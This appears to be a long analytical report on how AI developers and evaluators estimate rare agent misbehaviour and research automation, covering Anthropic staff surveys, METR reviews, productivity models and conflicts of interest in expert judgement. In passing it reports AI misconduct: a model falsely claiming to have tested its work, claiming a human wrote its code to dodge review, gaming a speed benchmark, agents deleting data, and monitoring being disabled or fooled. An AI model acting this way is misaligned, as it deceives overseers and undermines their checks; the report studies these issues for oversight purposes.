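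For example, suppose 30 of 100 employees believe a replacement is likely and 70 believe it is unlikely, but one in ten of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey will record 34 "likely" answers, seven of them mistaken. If the organisers contact only those 34 people, they will correct the seven mistakes and report 27, but they will miss the three people who mistakenly answered "unlikely". Contacting everyone would have given the correct figure of 30.

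METR's last criticism of the survey, also minor in its view, was its size. Its other two significant criticisms were about the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, but did not explain why AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but said the claim needed an argument. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance if models ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers would not measure that risk, even if the survey were perfect.

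METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is better evidence than a lack of reports about deleted files would be, because it would be hard for a model to automate a field without anyone noticing. But the evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

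### What 16 answers can show

Even if all 16 employees had answered "unlikely", we would know very little about how small they thought the chance was. Their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

The small sample adds a separate uncertainty. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, and a share p of its technical staff disagreed with them. The chance of picking nobody who disagreed would be (1 − p)^16. Setting this equal to 5% gives

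p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed, or 18% if only the 15 direct answers count. These are upper limits on the share of staff who thought a replacement was likely, not on the chance of a replacement. If the people who disagreed knew the model best, their opinion might have been worth more than the majority's.

Anthropic has run larger staff surveys, including one for its published study of how AI was changing its employees' work. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says that the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for the study in August 2025 and interviewed 53. With 132 random respondents and no dissent, the limit would have fallen from 17% to about 2%. More respondents would not have fixed the problem with the answer options, because all 132 could have thought the chance was 40%, just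 as all 16 could have.

The outcome also can't show much about the respondents' calibration, because they were all judging the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that even Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model, was well below the level of its engineers. The 16 were therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, although this again relies on Anthropic's own judgement. But someone who gave a replacement a 40% chance would also have given a 60% chance to it not happening.

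For rare misbehaviour, employees' counts of incidents would be more useful than their opinions. If each of the 16 had run 400 agent sessions in a month and none had seen an unauthorised deletion, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5 in 10,000 sessions. With 1,000 employees, the bound would be about 8 in a million. Both figures assume that employees notice and report every deletion. A developer can check this assumption against its own logs, which outside survey organisers usually can't do.

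### The survey on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it released only to selected partners. One of 18 employees thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but it didn't talk to them this time.

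Publishing the original answers was an improvement. Five out of 18 is also close to the five out of 16 who had given similar answers about Opus 4.6 before Anthropic contacted them. That makes the survey look insensitive to differences between models, since Mythos Preview was clearly better. However, the samples were small, and the respondents may have become stricter about what a researcher's job involves.

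By this time, Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace the whole research staff, so the old question was still somewhat useful for judging the first condition, but much less useful for the second.

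Anthropic now cited its staff's daily experience with the model, rather than the survey, as the main reason for its decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, judged that experience. The company admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky speed measurement.

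This is still expert judgement, with one person weighing what many employees have said and done. The examples show what kind of mistake the officer had in mind, but not how common such mistakes were, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limitations.

Anthropic also relied partly on interviews. Its measure of its models' overall ability had begun to rise faster before Mythos Preview, which could have meant AI was already speeding up AI research. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. It separately investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller or different than they had seemed. It acknowledged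 that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, the same weakness METR had found in the earlier follow-up.

### The fourfold productivity figure

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, and the geometric mean was about four times. Anthropic argued that this did not amount to doubling the pace of AI progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large.

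In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that Anthropic didn't define what was four times as large. He says it could mean how much faster all employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off, or how many times as many employees it would need. It could also mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or the share of the work that AI does.

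These numbers can be very different. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours with AI and produces what would have taken her 160 hours without it, so her work went four times as fast. If 100 of those 160 hours would have gone to charts and side projects worth little to the company, the useful part would have taken only 60 hours. By Greenblatt's first definition, AI made her about 1.5 times as productive. The problem is realistic, because The AI Report says that 27% of the AI-assisted work in Anthropic's 2025 survey consisted of tasks employees would not otherwise have done.

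Greenblatt's own guess for the first definition, which he holds with low confidence, is about 1.55 times. He estimates the effect on the pace of AI progress with a simple formula, in which S is the increase in employees' speed and computing power stays the same:

pace of progress = 2/3 × S^0.55 + 1/3.

The exponent is below 1 because faster employees still have to share the same computers. The fractions reflect Greenblatt's view that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. Progress is about 1.2 times as fast if S is 1.55, and about 1.75 times as fast if S is 4, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Greenblatt says that if he came to believe S was 4, he would cut his median forecast for when AI will match people at AI research from five years to about two and a half.

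The formula itself is uncertain. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with S at 4 these give a pace of 1.3 to 2.1 times. Under his preferred exponent, a doubling requires S to be about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate seems to imply that a doubling requires S to be 40, and for that the exponent would have to be about 0.25. Anthropic may have a different model or may have meant a different kind of productivity, but readers cannot tell which.

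Comparing the fourfold figure with the previous survey doesn't help much. In that survey, employees said that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. In a discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter converted that mean to a 2.52-fold speed-up and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better. But this compares an arithmetic mean with the fourfold figure, which is a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean was also very sensitive to one person's answer. If all 16 answered, leaving out the 700% estimate would have lowered it from 152% to 115%.

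Greenblatt still thinks that accurately capturing the views of employees, managers and leaders is currently one of the best ways to measure how much AI is speeding up work at AI companies, especially for models the public can't use. This argument is strong because outsiders could not try Mythos Preview on Anthropic's work, the automated tests had stopped being informative, and staff could see which parts of their work the model still couldn't do. Employees may be poorly calibrated, but it is hard at present to find anyone better placed to answer.

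He most wants to hear from employees who understand the different definitions and have thought carefully about them, even if they are not a representative sample. METR asks for a larger sample and a clear account of how long each person had used the model. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because few employees are likely to have thought about the definitions in depth.

### Later evidence from Anthropic

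Anthropic's later assessments used a wider range of evidence. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so the company could rely on the earlier assessment. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cited a comparison with human engineers, the trend in its models' abilities and external testing by METR. It again gave examples of the model's shortcomings.

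Some of those examples are closer to dangerous behaviour than to a lack of ability. In one, Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Anthropic collected these reports to show what its model couldn't do, but some also describe it deceiving people. A survey limited to whether the model can replace a researcher would miss such cases.

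Surveys continued, and at least one was much larger. The State of AI mentions an internal poll of 130 research staff in a later Anthropic report. According to the same report, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day between April and June 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

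Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk from automated research "very low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the second Risk Report, says that the new rating was "low" and that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was yet twice as fast.

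That conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic measures the speed of research. Outside reviewers can find problems that readers of a summary would miss. METR, for example, found the biased label and the missing answer only because it had seen more than the public had. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

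A developer could also have its own models rate how much of its research is done by AI. That would avoid leading questions and small samples of staff, but the models might make some of the same errors as the system they were rating. Employees could check the ratings by judging a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' answers. Even accurate ratings would measure only the share of work done by AI, which Greenblatt considers hard to convert into a gain in speed.

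Comparing developers would require asking staff at each company the same questions. Greenblatt would like a third party to survey or interview staff in a standard way across companies. METR might be able to do this, because the four developers in its pilot assessment gave it access to their most capable internal models.

### A better questionnaire

A better survey could, like Anthropic's, ask the people who use the model at work. It would have a neutral title, such as "Survey on using Claude for research", and would not mention which capabilities the company expects. Employees may still guess the purpose, but they would no longer see the expected answer above the question.

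The key question should ask for a number. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. For very small risks, "one in how many" would again be a better format, with the bounds before the best guess. The question could also be split in two:

- If you gave the model every task that a new entry-level researcher on your team receives in a month, how many of 100 such months would it complete to an acceptable standard, with today's tools?
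- How would your answer change if ten engineers spent three months improving the tools?

These questions separate what the model can do now from what it might do with better tools, and they specify how much work would go into those tools. They would also identify employees who think the model can do the tasks only with constant help, if the instructions specify how much help is allowed.

For productivity, the organisers should use Greenblatt's first definition and explain it with an example like the engineer and her side projects. They could ask separately how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. They should check whether employees who give the same answer to both questions have understood the difference.

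A random sample of perhaps 130 employees could report what they have seen, and a smaller panel of experienced users could estimate what the model can do. Using both groups would largely resolve the conflict between choosing a representative sample and choosing an informed one. The results should include how long each person had used the model and which version they used, because some of the experience that informed the Opus 4.6 survey was with earlier versions.

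Every respondent should get the same follow-up, ideally from an outside interviewer who hasn't seen their answers. If that takes too long, the organisers can interview a random selection from both sides. Respondents would then answer again in private, as in the IDEA protocol, and the company would publish both rounds and list missing answers separately. Before the survey, the company should decide what result would lead it to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

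To check calibration, the organisers could take 50 recent tasks from the company's records and ask employees to predict how many the model will complete. They would then run the model and have people who don't know the predictions judge the results. Employees who expect 40 successes when there are 15 have probably overestimated the model on the main question too. A developer could run this test fairly easily, though it would work better for short tasks than for projects that last weeks.

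For rare misbehaviour, the organisers would ask staff for the same monthly counts as in a survey of outside users, and also how often the agent falsely claimed to have tested its work. They could then compare the answers with the logs to estimate how many incidents staff had missed or not reported, though only among incidents the logs can reveal.

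## How commercial interests affect expert judgement

Employees who judge their own company's model often hold shares in the company, and outside evaluators rely on developers for access to models. No one knows how much these interests change estimates of rare AI behaviour. In medicine, where researchers have measured the effect, company-funded studies favour the company's product moderately more often than other studies do. The history of the Space Shuttle suggests that the effect on estimates of very small risks could be much larger.

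### Sponsored studies and medical guidelines

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of all independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference (ratio 1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

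Some of the difference could be innocent, since a company may pay to test only the drugs it already expects to work. But this wouldn't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar mismatch. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that independent researchers measured larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others.

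The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). TranspariMED (2017) lists the framing of questions and selective reporting among the ways sponsors can influence results. A reader of only the methods section of a developer's expert study could miss both.

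More recent figures show how the choice of statistic can exaggerate the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but trials with only industry funding were just 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor.

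Medical guidelines are closer to expert elicitation, because a panel weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts of interest.

| Type of document | Number | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% interval |
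|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | all of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The results for each type of document are compatible with no effect when taken separately. The combined result is clearer, but the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance. In 15 of the 21 studies they reviewed, the documents being compared might also have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect but does not prove one.

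Experts can also have interests other than money. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, though the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists may favour screening because they gain from it or because they believe in their work.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

A ratio of 1.3 for favourable conclusions can't be converted into an error in a failure rate. The best-known case involving failure rates is the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher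 figures and management gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
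| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers, so being an engineer did not guarantee a high estimate. The person with the least obvious stake gave the highest estimate.

Feynman based his own estimate on how long the engines had run. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting faults that engineers already knew about.

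Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. The fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. Feynman spoke to the engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. Hindsight is less of a concern for the range safety officer's estimate because he based it on nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 1 in 25 had failed. The appendix suggests that a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible with special care.

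In the closing passage, which Laboratorium (2003) reproduces, Feynman allows that the managers may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show a remarkable lack of communication with their own engineers. NASA is also a government agency, so its managers had an interest in keeping a programme going, not in profit. The case shows that estimates within one organisation can differ widely, but not how much of the difference came from self-interest.

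### How an interest can change an estimate

A company can obtain a reassuring estimate through its choice of experts, even if they all answer honestly. Suppose half of all qualified people think an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and the other half think it fails once in 100,000. The geometric mean of a balanced panel's estimates is 1 in 10,000. If the company recruits nine optimists and one pessimist, the mean falls to about 1 in 63,000.

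People with an interest in the answer can also word the question to suit it. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Feynman describes how shuttle officials abandoned this convention and counted only a completely fractured blade, so by their definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could similarly count a data deletion as a failure only if nobody managed to restore the data. The label above the key question in Anthropic's staff survey could also have steered answers.

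Experts can come to believe what suits their employer, and this is probably the hardest influence to detect. Feynman noticed that shuttle officials accepted a known weakness more readily each time a flight survived it. Staff who have watched an agent skip a confirmation step for months without harm could come to accept it in the same way. Their answers would be sincere, so a promise of anonymity would not change them.

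Other people know of a problem but keep quiet. If 20 of a company's 100 engineers think a system is unsafe and half of them are afraid to say so, a survey will record 10% instead of 20%.

Finally, the company may decide what to publish. Suppose it commissions three panels, each equally likely to estimate too high or too low, and publishes only the lowest result. That result will be too low seven times out of eight. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* cites studies of similar problems in medicine, where researchers with conflicts were more likely to report only certain outcomes, or to complete a trial without publishing it.

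### Incentives in AI

Before a release, a developer has a commercial interest in low estimates of risk, because a high estimate could mean a delay or expensive safeguards while competitors keep selling. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

A developer has a commercial interest in its models appearing safe, but also in their appearing highly capable, because customers and investors pay for capability. These interests can conflict. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, which was good publicity for the model but awkward for the company's argument that it had not dramatically accelerated AI research. A warning can also work as advertising, because a model too dangerous to release widely sounds very powerful. The direction of a developer's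 bias may therefore depend on the question. If the question is how often an agent disobeys its user, the commercial incentive more clearly favours a low answer, because few customers want to pay for a disobedient agent.

Employees who own equity share their company's commercial incentives. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed release cut the company's value by a tenth. But one answer to an internal survey will hardly affect the company's value, so employees have little financial reason to slant their answers. Loyalty, or a wish not to delay colleagues' work, may matter more.

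Many safety researchers have also built careers on the view that AI is dangerous, and their funders often share it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) thanks donors for their support and calls the organisation's Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. An evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might struggle to raise money. METR has still published some reassuring findings, including that agents inside AI companies could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation.

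### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

If working in industry strongly biased people's views of AI risk, we would expect industry researchers to give lower estimates than academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction from AI in both groups. Industry researchers were only slightly more hopeful about the overall effects of human-level AI. Their median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% for academics, and the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both groups.

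This is mildly reassuring, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most advanced models, and academics may have industry funding. Extinction is also remote and affects no particular product. The gap was wider on a question about companies. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence in companies' responsible use of AI. The difference alone does not prove bias, because industry experts may know more about what companies do, but it suggests that agreement on general questions may not extend to questions about an expert's own employer.

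Who chooses to take part in a survey can affect the results more than where they work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a version of the extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the earlier survey. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend such events are probably more worried to begin with. Researchers who had thought a lot about extinction also gave a higher median (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%), though this may be because people who were already worried thought about it more.

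Neither comparison separates safety researchers from other academics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) does so in a survey of 111 experts, and also asks how familiar they are with safety research. An elicitation about AI agents could record the same details, along with whether each expert holds equity in an AI developer.

### METR's terms with developers

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the companies it assesses for access to models that the public can't use. METR says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free usage.

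For the Frontier Risk Report, the four participating companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Other terms were more favourable to the companies. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers of a report on four companies can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. The company with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. If a fifth company with by far the most incidents had dropped out, the report could be accurate about the other four and still give too favourable a picture of the industry.

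Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, to protect its working relationships. It also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An editor might cut such claims about anyone, but METR might have kept flattering claims of the same quality, and outsiders cannot check whether it would have.

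Anthropic had more control over METR's May review of its report on automated research. A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information, though METR could say publicly if it did so. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not use the veto. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which made the veto much less dangerous than a secret one, because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared.

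The terms did not prevent serious criticism. The review called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and the donors' report describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool its monitoring of AI agents. Because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, these criticisms are more persuasive than praise from METR would be.

### Testimony against interest

The reason is that people say what suits them whether or not it is true, so hearing it changes little. Suppose a developer's staff give reassurance 95% of the time when a system is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the system is safe by

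0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6

when an employee gives reassurance. An employee who warns does so 40% of the time when the system is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe, which multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by

0.40/0.05 = 8.

Someone who was 50% confident that the system is safe would move to 61% after a reassurance, or 11% after a warning. Someone who started at 90% would move to 93% after a reassurance, or 53% after a warning.

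If ten employees gave reassurance independently, the odds would rise by a factor of about 100. But if all ten rely on the same test results and would always say the same thing, their combined reassurance raises the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

Interpreting warnings also requires knowing what share of employees gave them. At a company with 1,000 employees, these figures imply about 50 warnings even if the system is safe, and 400 if it isn't. A journalist who finds three worried employees learns little without knowing how many others would have said the same. The factor of 8 depends on false warnings being rare. If employees warned 20% of the time about safe systems, perhaps because of a grievance or a wish for attention, a warning would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.

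The calculation is reversed for a researcher whose funding depends on AI seeming dangerous. If that person warns about 95% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones, a warning is about 1.6 times as likely when a system is unsafe as when it is safe, and a reassurance is 8 times as likely when it is safe as when it is unsafe. METR's donors may value warnings while the companies that give it access may prefer reassurance, so it is harder to say which of its findings go against its interest.

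### The July 2026 employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appears at first to be clear testimony against interest, because slower AI development could reduce the value of the signatories' shares. They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will develop faster than people can understand or control them. The published copy has 1,171 signatories from AI companies, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after its release.

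But signing carried little risk for many of the signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta declined to comment and Google issued only a general statement about safety, so signing may have taken more courage at those two companies, although senior people at both signed.

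The letter's request may also suit the companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If they all slowed down together, none would lose ground, and a company in the lead might even benefit. thezvi notes that the wording lets people with different views of the risk sign, which probably helped to attract signatures but makes each one less informative.

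The signatures were not independent either. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and many signatories may have been reacting to the same news. The letter doesn't include the number of employees who saw it and decided not to sign, which makes the total harder to interpret.

The letter's most important limitation is that it calls for a policy and does not estimate a rate. An employee might sign because they believe agents deceive users once in 1,000 tasks, or because they believe agents almost never do so now but might in three years. If they would be equally likely to sign in either case, the signature is not evidence of which they believe. The letter is better evidence that many people inside these companies take the loss of control over AI seriously.

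Some of the personal comments come closer to expert testimony. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that margins for error will become increasingly small. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, writes that the recent pace of progress has been a shock. These people know the field they are describing, but they give no numbers. An independent organiser could collect numerical estimates by surveying the signatories and a similar number of colleagues who didn't sign.

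### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to disclose conflicts, but people often fail to do so. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines, and only one included a statement about its authors' interests. The researchers found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors. Even when an expert discloses owning shares, readers don't know whether to double the expert's estimate or multiply it by 100. Separate results for people with and without a stake are more useful to readers, as Feynman's table of engine estimates shows.

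Excluding people with conflicts of interest is a stricter safeguard. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* advises readers to rely mainly on guidelines and reviews by authors without financial conflicts. Many medical organisations require a majority of each guideline panel to be free of conflicts. Yet *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that 25 of 41 organisations with this rule had issued a guideline in which most committee members disclosed ties to industry. Somebody outside the organisation needs to enforce such a rule.

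In AI, outsiders also know less than company employees. Saeri and colleagues report that only nine of the experts in the MIT study worked at frontier AI companies, or 4% of those who gave their type of employer, while 45% worked at universities. Such a panel has little financial reason to reassure anyone, but few of its members will have seen an unreleased model in use. A reasonable compromise is for employees to report what they have seen and for outsiders with access to the logs to make the estimates.

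Anonymous answers should help people who are afraid to speak, but they don't reduce sincere bias. With 16 respondents, a manager may still guess who wrote what. Randomised response gives stronger protection. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but if 55% of all answers are "yes", about 10% of employees would truthfully have said so. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. With 100 employees, the 10% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction, and with 1,000 by about six.

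An independent organiser can prevent a company from choosing the panel, wording the question or suppressing the result, if the contract gives the organiser control over all three. Publishing the analysis plan in advance should also make it harder to pick out favourable results, but the evidence for this from medicine is weak. Among the most cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 89% of those with an available analysis plan and 88% of those without one. Trials differ in many other ways, so plans may still help, but they don't guarantee unbiased results.

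Scoring experts on seed questions can identify those who are generally too optimistic. It is less useful against deliberate bias, because an expert could answer the seed questions honestly and distort only the answer that matters to the company. Cash prizes for accuracy would have to offset much larger financial interests. An expert with $1 million in shares gains as much from a 0.01% rise in the share price as from a $100 prize.

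Whistleblower protection addresses the fear of speaking openly. In 2024, former OpenAI employees said in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. This is an allegation by people in dispute with the industry, and it doesn't measure how many warnings go unheard. Suppose that protection raised the share of employees who warn about an unsafe system from 40% to 70%, without causing more false warnings. A warning would then multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by 14 instead of 8, and a reassurance would multiply the odds that it is safe by 3.2 instead of 1.6. Because reassurances would be stronger evidence, a developer with a safe system would have a reason to want its employees to feel free to criticise it.

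## How evidence hierarchies rank expert testimony

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how far people can trust them to answer a given question. Medical hierarchies usually rank expert opinion lowest, even when the expert has nothing to gain from the answer. Doctors built the first hierarchies for questions about treatments, so these are not well suited to judging evidence about how often an AI agent misbehaves. But guideline writers have since distinguished what experts have seen from what they conclude from it, and that distinction is useful for AI.

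### Why medicine put expert opinion last

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published an early hierarchy with expert opinion at the bottom. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, note that some hierarchies still put it there. They say research is preferable because systematic methods reduce the risk that bias or chance will mislead people, and published methods let others judge how good the evidence is. A doctor who says that a drug works may be right, but others can't check which patients she is remembering and which she has forgotten. According to JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, vehemently rejected expert opinion.

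Experts can share a plausible line of reasoning that turns out to be wrong. Many doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats should have saved lives. But in a randomised trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Consulting more experts would not have exposed the mistake, because the reasoning was widely shared. The inference that an AI agent trained to ask for permission won't delete a database could fail in a similar way.

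Critics found the early hierarchies simplistic for always placing trials above other studies. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine accepts that even an anecdote can sometimes be definitive. If the account of the PocketOS deletion is accurate, it proves that an agent can wipe a production database without being told to, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### The Oxford levels of 2009 and 2011

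The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* (2009) ranks evidence separately for five kinds of question. Reviews of randomised trials come first for treatments, while reviews of studies that follow patients over time come first for how common a symptom is. In all five rankings, the lowest level, 5, includes "expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal". Read literally, this covers only unappraised opinion, and the table has no separate level for appraised opinion, such as estimates from experts whom the organisers scored on seed questions.

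Simple observations can reach level 1. A case series does so if all patients died before a treatment existed and some now survive, or if some died before and none do now. Similarly, suppose a developer's agents wrongly deleted data in 1 of 100 sessions, and then in none of the next 10,000 after the developer made them ask for confirmation before deleting anything. Few people would ask for a trial. But if the old rate was 1 in 100,000, there was already a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 sessions without a wrongful deletion, so the result would be almost no evidence that asking for confirmation helped.

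*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) simplified the earlier levels, added a separate question about rare harms, and dropped expert opinion. For most questions, level 5 is now "mechanism-based reasoning", meaning an inference from how the body or the treatment works. Some users have put expert opinion back in. For instance, the table in *Methotrexate in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* includes it in brackets after mechanism-based reasoning.

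Two of the 2011 questions seem relevant to rare AI behaviour, and their rankings are very different.

| Level | How common is the problem? | What are the rare harms? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local, current surveys of a random sample, or a census | Review of randomised trials, or a trial on the individual patient |
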